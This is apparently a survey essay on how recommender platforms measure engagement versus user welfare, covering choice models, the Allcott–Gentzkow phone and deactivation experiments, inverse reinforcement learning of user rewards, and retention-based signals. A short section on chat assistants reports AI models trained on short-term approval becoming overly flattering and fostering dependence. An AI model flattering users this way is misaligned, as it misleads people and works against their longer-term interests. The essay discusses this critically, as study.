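In each round the platform recommends two items, and the user takes one of them or does something else. The value of each option is a base value plus a random term that the user can see, so the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann formula, as in Rust's model of engine replacement. Doing something else has a base value of 0. Items are either popular or niche. Popular items have the same base value for everyone, say 1. Niche items have a base value of −1 for most people and a very high one for a few, with an average of 0. If one user in a thousand loves niche items, they have a base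 value of 999 for that user.

Engagement is the share of rounds in which the user takes a recommendation, with later rounds counting for less. Any user offered two popular items takes one 84 per cent of the time. A niche lover offered niche items takes one almost every time, so identifying that person raises their engagement by only 16 percentage points, however much their welfare improves. To find out who that is, the platform has to show everybody a niche item, which lowers the engagement of the other 999 users from 84 to 76 per cent until the platform learns that they aren't interested. Besbes and colleagues prove that if niche lovers are rare enough, a platform that maximises engagement never recommends a niche item.

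They compare this with a policy that starts by offering one item of each type. It keeps doing so only while the probability that the user loves niche items, given their choices so far, has not fallen below its starting value. When the discount factor is 0.99 per round and niche lovers are very rare, this policy lowers engagement by 0.12 per cent and raises average utility by 53.4 per cent.

The second figure depends heavily on how the model is set up. Niche items must have an average value of 0, so the fewer people love them, the more those people must value them. A tiny minority therefore gets the whole gain, while nearly everyone else loses slightly from the trial. Besbes and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with a smoother spread of values, again where few people liked niche items. These results show that a measure which counts every choice as 1 can miss most of what the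 choices are worth, but they don't show how much a real platform's users are missing.

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) gets a starker result from a rational user who wants information. In its example, the user must choose between two actions that look equally good. The right one gains them 1, the wrong one loses them 1, and each unit of time spent waiting reduces their payoff by 2. The best feed for this user provides a tip that is right 73 per cent of the time, which leaves them with a gain of 0.24 after accounting for the wait. The platform can instead provide a tip that is right 92 per cent of the time but takes nearly four times as long to arrive. The user then gains only 0.02, but they stay because that is still better than guessing. Hébert and Zhong prove that a platform with complete control over the information will reduce this gain to zero. A foresighted user also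 gains nothing from the most moreish app they will still open, but the user who waits for a tip never watches anything against their better judgement.

The three explanations call for different remedies. Kleinberg and colleagues treat autoplay as a feature that raises p, so turning it off would help a user who keeps watching on impulse. It would not help the niche lover, who chooses deliberately in every round but has never seen a niche item. Once the platform offered one, an observer could learn that person's preferences by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

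## What field studies show about engagement and wellbeing

The models of video apps show how someone could spend longer on an app and get less out of it, but not how often this happens to real users or how much those users lose. Researchers can't work that out from a log of viewing times, so they have run experiments in which people limit their own use in advance, give up an app for money, or report how they feel about what an app has shown them.

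### Limits that people set a day ahead

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts. Participants installed an app that recorded their screen time. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. The 1,933 people in the final analysis initially spent an average of 153 minutes a day on these six.

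The experiment randomly assigned people to each of two treatments independently. One let people set a daily limit, effective the next day, on their use of any app on their phone. The other paid people $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the six apps during one three-week period.

| | Limits | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily use of the six apps | −22 minutes (16%) | −56 minutes (39%) |
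| Daily time moved to other phone apps | 12 minutes | None detected |
| Change in a wellbeing index, in standard deviations | +0.04, not significant | +0.09, borderline |

More than three weeks after the last survey, 78 per cent of participants still had limits that would have restricted their original use, although nobody had paid them to set limits. On average, participants gave up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting feature.

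The limits started a day later, so anyone setting one was choosing in advance to restrict their use. Habit and pressure from friends can both increase use, but they are normally also present when the person sets the limit, so neither explains why the person would want one. The demand for limits is therefore better evidence of impulse than the amount of use is.

This evidence isn't conclusive. Participants had step-by-step guidance in the surveys to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. People could also "snooze" many of the limits. If everyone had kept to their limits, this would have cut 53 minutes a day from their original use across all apps. The actual reduction was much smaller, mainly because of snoozing. A person who snoozes a limit may be giving in to temptation,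 or may have a good reason that they didn't foresee the day before.

The bonus showed that people used the apps partly out of habit. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the people who had received them still used the six apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes a day less. Allcott and colleagues stress that a habit isn't in itself a mistake, since people may use an app more because they have learned to get more out of it.

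People were also inattentive to their habits. They knew about the bonus three weeks in advance, and anyone who took habit fully into account would have started cutting back early to make the paid period easier. The study's model predicts an early reduction of 16 minutes a day, but people cut back by only about 2. Yet in surveys, the same people predicted quite accurately that the effect of the bonus would outlast the payments. Someone who thinks about habits only when planning might therefore set a limit without being especially impulsive at the moment of use.

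Mistaken beliefs about future use were a smaller factor. People who received neither treatment underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4 per cent, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use.

### From 22 minutes to 31 per cent

The experiment's best-known estimate is that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the use of these apps. Allcott and colleagues calculated it in three steps from the two treatments rather than measuring it directly.

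1. The bonus of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. If demand is linear, a reduction of a full hour would take about $2.68 an hour.
2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. A charge of 2.68 × 24.3/60 = $1.09 an hour would have the same effect, so the researchers take $1.09 an hour as the strength of the temptation.
3. An extra minute of daily use now adds 0.34 minutes in the next three-week period, 0.10 in the one after that, and so on, for a total of 0.49. Those extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn. In the long run, each minute due to temptation therefore becomes 1/(1 − 0.49), or about 1.96 minutes.

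Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives 48 minutes a day, which is 31 per cent of 153 minutes. In their policy brief *Digital addiction evidence and policy implications*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) round this to about one-third of social media use.

The second step assumes that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. The third has a clearer problem because, if habit amplifies temptation, the effect of the limits should have grown as the habit faded, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some motivation to use the limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to prices. They consider their 31 per cent estimate conservative because most of the alternative assumptions they tried gave higher figures, but the reduction they observed was 16 per cent.

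The loss of welfare can be small even when a large share of use is unwanted. An unwanted minute is worth less than whatever else the person could have done with it, but the shortfall grows from almost nothing for the first such minute to $1.09 an hour for the last. The average shortfall is half of that, so 24.3 unwanted minutes a day cost the person about 22 cents, or $4.62 over three weeks. This is close to the $4.20 that people gave up for the limits.

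That calculation leaves out any lasting effect of the habit on the person, which is why Allcott and colleagues don't offer a full welfare analysis. Years of scrolling might leave someone better informed or more anxious. Since people barely considered their habits when deciding how much to use the apps, their decisions give almost no evidence of whether those habits are good for them. Similarly, if a person ignores the next morning's tiredness when making a choice at eleven at night, an observer can learn little from that choice about how bad the tiredness is for them.

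Many people used their phones about as much as they wanted to. At the start of the study, 42 per cent said they used their phone the right amount, and most said it made their life better, while 19 per cent said worse. On average, people wanted to cut their time on Facebook by 22 per cent, leave email, news and maps as they were, and spend slightly more time on music and podcasts. Allcott and colleagues used the limits people set for themselves to estimate how much temptation affected each person's use. The estimate was less than 10 minutes a day for about a quarter of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

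The amount of use was a poor guide to who would benefit from help. The researchers combined the survey answers about addiction, ideal screen time and wellbeing into one index, which both treatments improved by about 0.2 standard deviations. The improvement was two to three times as large among people who said at the start that they wanted to cut down, and among those who reported more symptoms of addiction, but it differed little between heavy and light users. A company that looked only at viewing times would therefore have trouble working out which users wanted to watch less.

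### Paying people to leave

The phone experiment, run early in the coronavirus pandemic, had fewer than 2,000 participants, so it could easily miss small changes in mood. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger experiments from the weeks before the 2020 American presidential election. Meta, which owns both platforms, invited users to take part and deactivated their accounts. The outside academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

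The main samples were 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all of whom spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27 per cent could earn $150 by staying off it for six weeks. The rest received $25 for staying off for the first week only, so the comparison measures the effect of five more weeks away. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

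Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Facebook result is statistically significant, but the Instagram result does not meet the researchers' preset standard for significance after they adjust for the number of outcomes tested.

Both effects are small. The Facebook effect would move a typical user from the 50th percentile to the 52.4th. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, the change is equivalent to about 4 people in 100 saying that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, according to a review that Allcott and colleagues cite.

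What people did with their time helps explain the small effects. Among participants who let the researchers track their phones, leaving Facebook freed 37 minutes a day, but total app use fell by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram freed 20 minutes, and total app use didn't detectably change. The experiments therefore mostly compare Facebook and Instagram with other apps, and they show little about what would happen if the person with the late nights went to bed instead of watching videos.

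Seven earlier experiments had also asked people to stay off social media for at least a week. Their effects averaged 0.11 standard deviations, with more weight given to the more precise results, but varied widely. Roberto Mosquera and colleagues found almost no effect in a small sample, while Jeffrey Lambert and colleagues found a large effect in an even smaller one. A 2020 experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and two others found an effect between these two.

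| Experiment | People | Time away | Improvement in wellbeing (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosquera and colleagues | 151 | Facebook, 1 week | 0.02, not significant |
| 2020 election, Instagram | 13,480 | 5 additional weeks | 0.041, not significant after adjustment |
| 2020 election, Facebook | 17,802 | 5 additional weeks | 0.060 |
| Allcott, Gentzkow and two others | 1,637 | Facebook, 4 weeks | 0.09 |
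| Lambert and colleagues | 140 | Social media, 1 week | 0.47, with a very wide margin of error |

Some groups may differ from the averages. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while the effects for other Instagram users were less than half as large and indistinguishable from zero. On Facebook, the benefit was larger for people over 35. Allcott and colleagues hadn't planned these comparisons, so the results need confirmation. The benefits were not significantly different for heavy and light users.

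Fewer than one per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiments, and only those willing to leave the platforms for $25 a week could take part. People who depend on the platforms for work or friendships may well have refused. Participants left while their friends stayed, so the results don't show what would happen if everyone left together. Participants also knew they were in an experiment, which may have affected their answers.

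Impulse could explain these findings, but other explanations fit them equally well. A person might open Facebook out of habit, because they wrongly expect it to cheer them up, or because their friends organise everything there. They might also know that it slightly lowers their mood but think that news of their family is worth it, in which case they aren't making a mistake. To distinguish impulse from these other explanations, the researchers would have needed to observe a choice that people made in advance, as in the phone experiment.

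Allcott and colleagues also used their data to test the methods most earlier researchers had relied on, such as comparing heavy users with light users or comparing the same person at different times. These methods gave estimates that were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes had the wrong sign. A company that matched its usage logs to a mood survey could therefore conclude that its app makes people happier when it makes them less happy.

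### What people click on and what they say they want

An app can also show people worse material without changing how long they stay. Anwar and colleagues describe a study of Twitter (now X) in which Milli and colleagues compared the platform's engagement-based recommendations with recommendations based on users' stated preferences. Users felt fewer negative emotions and were more satisfied when political tweets were ranked by their stated preferences. The engagement-based recommendations also contained more antisocial content.

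This is direct evidence that engagement and stated preferences can favour different posts. But it concerns people's reactions to political tweets, not how they fare in the following weeks, so it can't show that the ranking makes anyone's life worse. It also doesn't separate impulse from other reasons for engaging. Someone may reply to an infuriating tweet because they can't resist, because they feel obliged to correct it, or because they expected something different when they opened it. If the platform also learns from other people's clicks, it may show someone tweets that nothing in their own behaviour suggests they want.

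A study of the film rental service Quickflix, which Anwar and colleagues also describe, comes closer to testing for impulse because the same people chose among the same films at two different times. Customers added DVDs to a queue and chose later which to watch. Milkman and colleagues found that customers watched and returned films in a different order from the one their queues suggested they wanted. They may still have had good reasons for changing their minds, since a demanding film can be a poor choice after a hard day.

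Choices also depend on the available alternatives. Anwar and colleagues report that one of them rented *Lawrence of Arabia*, which is nearly four hours long, and returned it unwatched after four months, but eventually watched it on a 15-hour flight. An observer with only the rental record would have underestimated how much that person wanted to see it.

### Inferring satisfaction from clicks

In *MTRec*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate users' satisfaction without asking them. They call the satisfaction a person gets from responding to an item the *mental reward*. In their example, a reader clicks on an attractive headline and dislikes the article, but an ordinary recommender counts the click as a success.

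Zhao and colleagues model the user as the decision maker in a Markov decision process. The state is the user's history together with the item on the screen, and the actions are a positive response, such as a click, and a negative one, such as skipping. They assume that users act to maximise their total mental reward over time. From the log they estimate the Q-values that best explain the responses, and then work backwards to the reward:

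r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[ln Σ exp Q(s′, b)]

The logarithm is the value of the next state in maximum-entropy IRL with a noise scale of 1, and E averages over possible next states. The method estimates a range of Q-values for each action rather than one number, because the same video may please someone one day and bore them another. It also penalises large rewards, which helps select one of the many reward functions that fit the log, much as Ng and Russell's rules of thumb did.

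The recommender then uses the inferred rewards as an additional training signal. Ordinary training raises the estimated click probability for items that the user clicked on. The additional signal raises this estimate when the inferred reward for clicking is higher than the reward for skipping, and lowers it when the reward for clicking is lower. For example, if the user clicked on a headline but the inferred reward is −0.3 for clicking and 0.1 for skipping, the additional signal lowers the estimate.

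The difficulty lies in getting that −0.3 from the log. Suppose that the log-odds of clicking on this kind of headline are 1, and that the article puts the reader off the topic, so that clicking leads to a state worth 2 units less than skipping does. With a discount factor of 0.9, the formula requires

r(click) − r(skip) = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

If the click had no later consequences, the difference would be only 1. The worse the consequences, the more rewarding the click appears, because the method assumes that the reader foresaw them and clicked anyway. That assumption fails for a reader whom the headline misled. Similarly, the inferred reward for a late-night video rises with how bad the tired morning is assumed to be.

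Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is almost impossible to check the inferred rewards directly, because nobody has recorded the true ones. They offer two indirect checks. First, the average reward falls over the first ten steps of a session, as it would if users were getting tired. Second, the model assigns low rewards to some responses that users gave, which the researchers interpret as a mismatch between behaviour and preference. But any model that allows for randomness will sometimes assign low rewards to actions people took, whether or not those people were disappointed.

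Their other tests measure how well the recommender predicts or attracts engagement. On Amazon data, adding the mental rewards slightly improved most recommenders' ability to rank items by how likely users were to respond positively. The gains were larger on a measure that favours models likely to follow long sequences of user activity. In a simulated version of the shopping site Taobao, adding the rewards raised the click rate of one recommender from 54 to 68 per cent and of another from 71 to 91 per cent.

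Zhao and colleagues tested MTRec for seven days on a short-video platform with tens of millions of daily users. The existing recommender had learned only from clicks. Adding the mental rewards increased average viewing time by about 7 per cent, and the researchers concluded that this showed the recommendations were better. They didn't report whether users were more satisfied.

The live test shows that the inferred rewards contain something useful for keeping people watching, but it can't show what that is. In the two-phase model of a session, the original user watches 11 videos and has a net utility of 4. If sessions become 7 per cent longer, net utility rises to about 4.4 when the cause is that the reflective system wants more videos, but falls to about 3.2 when the cause is that the videos are more moreish. Seven days is also too short to find out whether users who are watching more than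 they want will eventually quit.

Whether longer viewing benefits someone also depends on what they would otherwise have done. Anwar and colleagues contrast a person who would have spent the time on something equally idle with a student who should be revising for an exam. Extra viewing may be good for the first person and bad for the student, even though the platform records the same viewing time for both.

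The phone experiment is evidence against using viewing time to measure satisfaction. The limits reduced use by 16 per cent, yet people chose them and gave up money for them. People with access to the limits also became more likely to say that their phone made their life better.

### Ratings of chat assistants

Companies that train chat assistants can use people's opinions as well as their behaviour. Raters say which of two responses they prefer, and training makes responses like that one more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this works well when raters can judge success immediately, as with computer code, but less well for relationship advice, because raters have to choose before anyone knows how the advice turned out. They propose that companies offer an optional mode designed for users' long-term wellbeing.

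The best-known example of the problem is an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the company withdrew in 2025 because it had made the model too flattering. Anderson and colleagues see this as evidence that optimising for short-term approval can work against users' longer-term interests. The episode shows that a company can release a model that flatters people more than they like, but not how the flattery affected them. Some users also complained that a later model was too cold.

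Anderson and colleagues also cite measured results. Cheng and colleagues found that language models endorse questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do, and that flattering models make users more dependent on them and less inclined to act considerately towards others. Luettgau and colleagues found that people readily took personal advice from an assistant but their wellbeing didn't improve. This null result counts against the idea that willingness to take advice shows that the advice helps, but it isn't evidence of harm.

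Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, based on a review of other people's research. In one study they describe, cancer specialists who used AI for a year became more productive at first but gradually lost expertise. Other studies suggest that AI companions can reduce loneliness, and people who already have a moderate social network may benefit from them in the long term. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that training on short-term ratings isn't the only cause of the harms they describe. To measure its contribution, researchers would have to train otherwise identical assistants, some on immediate judgements and others on delayed ones, and compare how their users fare.

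Little of this evidence points to impulse. A user who believes a flattering answer is mistaken rather than impulsive, and may still believe it the next day. The specialists lost skill gradually, and they could have thought carefully each time before choosing to use AI. A company could therefore recruit raters with perfect self-control and still train an assistant that leaves its users worse off, because the raters would judge the answers before the consequences appeared.

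## Extra evidence that can separate impulse from value

A company that records only clicks and viewing times can't tell whether its users are glad to be watching or failing to stop. It could collect other evidence, such as what people choose in advance, how they rate a film afterwards, which posts they ask to see less of, and when they come back. To learn about value from this evidence, the company has to add a normative assumption, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and each assumption fails in some ordinary cases.

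### Films that people order and then put off

A binding choice at breakfast about whether to watch a video late that night can reveal present bias, because the video and the tiredness the next morning are both still in the future. Quickflix customers made a similar pair of choices when they queued DVDs days ahead and then decided on the night which to watch. The most popular plan let them keep three films at home indefinitely without a late fee.

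Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, analysed four months of records from 4,474 customers, who rented 101,545 DVDs. They based their measure of each film on a survey in which 145 American volunteers scored films from 1 to 7 both as "should" films, which have long-term value, and as "want" films, which have short-term value. Documentaries tend to be "should" films and action films tend to be "want" films. The same customer kept a film longer the more of a "should" film it was. Customers were also more likely to return two films in the reverse of the order they rented them if the first one rented was more of a "should" film. This effect was small, a 1.3 per cent increase in the probability of a reversal from a baseline of 12 per cent.

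An observer who reads these delays as impulse has to assume that the only relevant change between the two choices was how soon the film would be watched. But customers can have good reasons for putting off a demanding film. Milkman and colleagues tested this explanation by checking whether customers kept documentaries longer even after they had more experience renting films. If they had good reasons for the delay, they should have continued, but the difference shrank as the same people rented more films. Milkman and colleagues concluded that customers were learning to control their present bias. The same change would appear if customers had overestimated their taste for documentaries and learned to order only the ones they were keen to see.

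The order of rental also doesn't always match the customer's plan, because Quickflix sent the next film in the queue when the first was unavailable. Volunteers, rather than the customers themselves, scored the films, so a historian who watches documentaries for fun would count as choosing long-term value.

### Paying for restraint

Giving something up to restrict one's own later choices, as the Christmas club savers did, is stronger evidence of impulse. Milkman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ashraf and colleagues offered commitment savings accounts to former clients of a bank in the Philippines. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more present bias were more likely to accept. Malmendier and Della Vigna found that present bias could explain why gym members chose a flat fee when paying for each visit would have been cheaper.

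Here the observer assumes that people accept the restriction because they foresee temptation. A woman might instead want a locked account so that she can refuse relatives who ask for loans. A flat membership fee is even harder to interpret, because it suits a sophisticated member who wants each visit to feel free, a naive member who expects to go more often than they will, and someone who dislikes variable bills.

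Prices can reflect the same behaviour. Oster and Scott Morton found that worthy magazines cost more by subscription, relative to their newsstand price, than magazines that people read on impulse. We would expect this if readers find worthy magazines more attractive when ordering for the year ahead than when standing at the newsstand. Wertenbroch found that supermarkets gave larger quantity discounts on 30 "vices" than on 30 comparable "virtues", as they might if shoppers bought vices in small packs to ration themselves. But publishers and shops also set prices for other reasons, and neither result shows whether any particular buyer was resisting an impulse.

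### Ratings given afterwards

Most platforms can't make people choose a day ahead, but they can ask for a rating afterwards. Anwar and colleagues assume that both choices and ratings depend on an item's value to the person, which they call *enrichment*, and on its temptation. They also assume that value counts for more in ratings, because people think more carefully when they rate.

Suppose that choices give value a weight of 0.25 and temptation a weight of 0.75, and that ratings reverse these weights. Item A has a choice score of 5 and a rating score of 3, so

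0.25 × value + 0.75 × temptation = 5

0.75 × value + 0.25 × temptation = 3

Solving the two equations gives A a value of 2 and a temptation of 6. Item B has a choice score of 3 and a rating score of 2.5, which gives it a value of 2.25 and a temptation of 3.25. People choose A more readily and rate it more highly, but B is better for them.

This conclusion depends on the weights. If the platform keeps the choice weights but changes how much ratings depend on value, it gets different answers from the same scores.

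| Weight of value in ratings | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 0.8125 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

If ratings reflect only value, as in the last row, A is the better item. All three rows fit the choices and ratings perfectly, so we can't tell from the scores which row is right.

The ranking by value also depends on the units of the choice scores. If people always take the option with the highest choice score, halving every score leaves their behaviour unchanged. But with the original weights, A would then have a value of 3.25 and B a value of 3, which again puts A first.

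Anwar and colleagues estimate the weights together with the values by assuming that each item has only a few hidden characteristics and that people differ in how much they care about each one. Without restrictions like this one, the data would contain no information about the weights, because a single person's two scores are compatible with any two different weights. They also assume that the platform can convert a star rating into a rating score.

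People's ratings sometimes break the central assumption that ratings reflect value and not temptation. Someone who gives a thriller five stars while still excited by the ending may be weighting temptation as heavily as when they chose it. If they give a documentary five stars because they feel they ought to admire it, the rating reflects neither value nor temptation.

### When the most valuable item is the wrong recommendation

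Even a platform that knew every item's value couldn't simply recommend the best one, because the person can ignore the recommendation and do something else. Anwar and colleagues give the example of a person whose alternative is online gambling. To illustrate with invented numbers and the same choice weights as before, if gambling has a value of −2 and a temptation of 6, its choice score is 4.

| Recommendation | Value | Temptation | Choice score | What the person does | Value they get |
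|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on language models | 6 | 2 | 3 | Gambles | −2 |
| Popular science programme | 3 | 5 | 4.5 | Watches | 3 |
| Cat video | 1 | 7 | 5.5 | Watches | 1 |

The talk is the most valuable item, but recommending it leads to the worst result because it isn't tempting enough to keep the person from gambling. Recommending the science programme works best, but only if the platform doesn't show the cat video next to it, which the person would choose instead. If the alternative were exam revision with a value of 8 and no temptation, its choice score would be 2. Any of the three recommendations would then draw the person away from revision, which is better for them, so the platform should recommend nothing.

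When the platform doesn't know which alternative the person has that evening, it can calculate the expected result of each recommendation:

P(accept) × value of item + [1 − P(accept)] × average value of the alternatives

Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the item with the best expected result in each round is also the best strategy over many rounds, if the platform knows everything except which alternative is available. To estimate P(accept), they assume that the alternatives' choice scores follow a normal distribution. They suggest using short surveys to learn the alternatives' average value.

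Another assumption is that an alternative's choice score gives the platform no information about its value. This fails if the most tempting alternatives, such as gambling, are also the worst. The people who reject the science programme will then mostly do so to gamble. The platform, using the average value of all alternatives, would underestimate how much those people lose and would recommend items that are not tempting enough.

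Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, apply a similar idea to outings, where someone may cross town for a highly rated restaurant and then wish they had stayed near home. Under one of their rules, an app recommends a trip only if the enjoyment is likely enough to outweigh the burden of travelling. Under another, it recommends a trip only if it expects the trip to be nearly as good as the best available alternative. An impulsive person might not choose that alternative, so the second rule can reject a trip that would have been better than what they actually do. They tested the rules on simulated travellers.

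### Testing the ratings method

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on 1,000 simulated users and 250 items. Value had a weight of around 0.25 in the users' choices and around 0.75 in their ratings. The users first received 25 rounds of random recommendations, then 50 rounds chosen by one of five methods. Their method gave users more value than recommending by value alone, temptation alone, ratings or clicks, even when it had to estimate everything from past choices and ratings. In the simulation where the platform's items were more valuable but less tempting than the alternatives, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept users away from the less valuable alternatives.

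The simulated users behaved as the model assumes, with ratings that reflect value more than choices do. The result therefore shows that the estimates can be good enough to use if real people behave this way, but it doesn't show whether they do.

The researchers then turned to MovieLens, a website where people rate films. Its data contain 32 million ratings but no record of which films the site recommended or which ones people chose from a list, so the researchers had to simulate the clicks. They took a sample of users and films, worked out what a ratings-based recommender would have shown each user at the time of each rating, and treated the film the user rated as the one they chose from that list. If the rated film was outside the sample, it counted as the alternative.

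They also assumed that MovieLens ratings are free of temptation, because people visit the site to rate films, not watch them. They estimated how tempting each film was from the ratings and the simulated clicks, then treated those estimates as the truth and simulated 50 more rounds. Their method did better than recommending by ratings or by clicks.

The test used real films and ratings, but in a world that the researchers had built from their own model, where they had already proved that their strategy is the best one. The assumption about ratings is what puts A above B in the earlier example. If temptation does affect MovieLens ratings, the method could rank the films wrongly and the test would not reveal it.

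### Buttons that people rarely press

Some actions express a clearer judgement than a click does. For example, Twitter let people choose "See less often" on a tweet. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses this button as an *anchor*, an action whose connection to value the designer is willing to assume. The paper treats value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each tweet and estimates the probability of a yes from everything the person did with the tweet.

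In the simplest case, people never press the button on tweets they value and press it on a fixed share of the others, say 2 per cent. If they press it on 0.5 per cent of the tweets they have replied to, then they don't value a quarter of those tweets, because 0.5 is a quarter of 2. The same calculation works for other actions.

| What the person did | How often they also pressed the button | Share of these tweets they value |
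|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 0.8% | 60% |
| Replied | 0.5% | 75% |
| Retweeted | 0.1% | 95% |

These figures are invented, but their order matches what Milli and colleagues found when they applied their model to millions of Twitter users. Retweets were stronger evidence of value than replies, and replies were stronger evidence than clicks.

The general method allows the chance of pressing the button to depend on what else the person did. It requires that pressing the button always carries some information about value. It also requires that no other action depends on whether the person presses the button, which is reasonable because people usually press it last. Finally, the probability that someone who pressed the button valued the tweet must be the same whatever they did before.

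The designer then has to supply some numbers, including the share of all tweets that people value, which Milli and colleagues set at a half. In the table, raising it to three-quarters would increase the valued share of clicked tweets from 60 to 80 per cent. The order of the three actions would stay the same, so the choice matters little for ranking tweets, but it would matter to a platform deciding whether to show anything at all.

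The method also requires an estimate of how often valued and unvalued tweets lead to the actions that come before pressing the button. Milli and colleagues get this by comparing tweets shown at random with tweets selected by an algorithm. Suppose that people click on 20 per cent of the random tweets and 30 per cent of the selected ones, and that the designer guesses that they value 30 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. The designer would then infer that people click on 55 per cent of the tweets they value and 5 per cent of the others. But Milli and colleagues warn that an algorithm that has learned to attract clicks might raise the click rate with sensational tweets that people don't value more. The designer would then mistake successful clickbait for evidence that people click on what they value.

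An anchor may also miss impulse entirely. People might press "See less often" on tweets that annoy them but never on the funny videos that keep them up late. The model would then infer that they value all of the videos. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of anchor helps determine what "value" means in the model. With this button, it could mean little more than not being annoying. They assessed their results qualitatively rather than by engagement, because engagement was the measure they wanted to replace.

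### Asking a few people and predicting the rest

A platform can also ask people whether their time was well spent. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) notes that such surveys usually reach only a small share of users and suggests predicting how everyone else would answer.

This works if people who behave alike would give similar answers, but the two people who stay up on 73 work nights in 100 would not. A late night is worth 1 to the person without present bias and −8 to the other. If people with this log are split evenly between the two kinds and answer accurately, the best prediction from the log is −3.5 for everyone. This is correct on average but wrong for every individual, and a platform that acted on it would discourage people without present bias from watching videos that were good for them.

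The Knight-Georgetown Institute also suggests treating the accounts someone follows as a sign of long-term preference. A follow resembles an entry in a rental queue, because the person decides in advance what they want to see. Follows can mislead when someone follows a colleague out of politeness or a gossip account on impulse. Considered choices may also be less wholesome than designers hope. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a Twitter study that tried ranking by stated preferences, acknowledges that people might still prefer divisive or hostile posts after reflection.

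### When people come back

A platform can record every user's return visits without a survey. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that an impulse brings people back soon or not at all, whereas a useful session makes them more likely to return, and this effect lasts a long time.

They model visits as a *Hawkes process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. Seismologists use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. If a session took place t days ago, it adds

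α₁β₁e^(−β₁t) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂t)

to the current rate of visits. Here α₁ is the average number of further visits that the session triggers through impulse, and α₂ is the number it triggers through its value to the person. Both depend on what the person saw. β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the two effects fade, and β₁ is larger because impulse is assumed to fade faster. There is also a constant base rate of visits that no earlier session has caused.

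Let β₁ be 4 and β₂ be 1, the values that Agarwal and colleagues use in most of their simulations, and compare two sessions.

| | Moreish session (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) | Valuable session (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Further visits triggered, on average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Added visits per day, immediately afterwards | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Added visits per day, one day later | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Added visits per day, two days later | 0.01 | 0.05 |

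The timing of visits can distinguish impulsive sessions from valued ones, because a sum of two exponentials with different decay rates can be split into those two parts in only one way. Agarwal and colleagues use this fact to prove that, given enough visits, an observer can work out both the person's impulsive tastes and their longer-lasting ones. Counting visits isn't enough, because with a base rate of 0.3 visits a day, a feed made up entirely of either kind of session produces 0.3/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6 visits a day in the long run.

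The proof requires that the two effects fade at different rates, that the sessions vary enough to reveal the person's reaction to every kind of content, and that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the person visited before. An ordinary feed violates the last condition if it changes what it shows someone who has been away for a week.

The method also needs a lot of data. Agarwal and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data generated by their own model. In one test, they used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would take about 280 years to produce that many sessions. A platform could pool the records of similar users, but would have to assume that they share the same tastes. The estimates of the user's tastes were very poor when the two effects faded at the same rate, but improved quickly as the difference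 between the rates grew.

However much data the observer has, the calculation finds only a fast effect and a slow one, and it is an assumption that the slow one is value. In Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment, people who had been paid to use certain apps less were still using them less weeks after the payments stopped. Habits can therefore fade slowly too, and the model would count those habits as value. Agarwal and colleagues say that they leave long-term addiction out of the model. They cite evidence that value and long-term retention go together, and expect the method to be a better guide than engagement even if the model is only roughly right.

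The observer can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who finds clear instructions for fixing a tap may have no reason to come back. In the model, a session can never make later visits less likely, so the observer would conclude the instructions were worth little.

### What Pinterest learns from retention

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that people's returns to Pinterest, a website for finding and saving images, are too rare and too delayed to train a recommender on directly. They therefore looked for behaviour within a session that predicts retention, and rewarded Pinterest's recommender for producing it. They call these signals *downstream rewards*.

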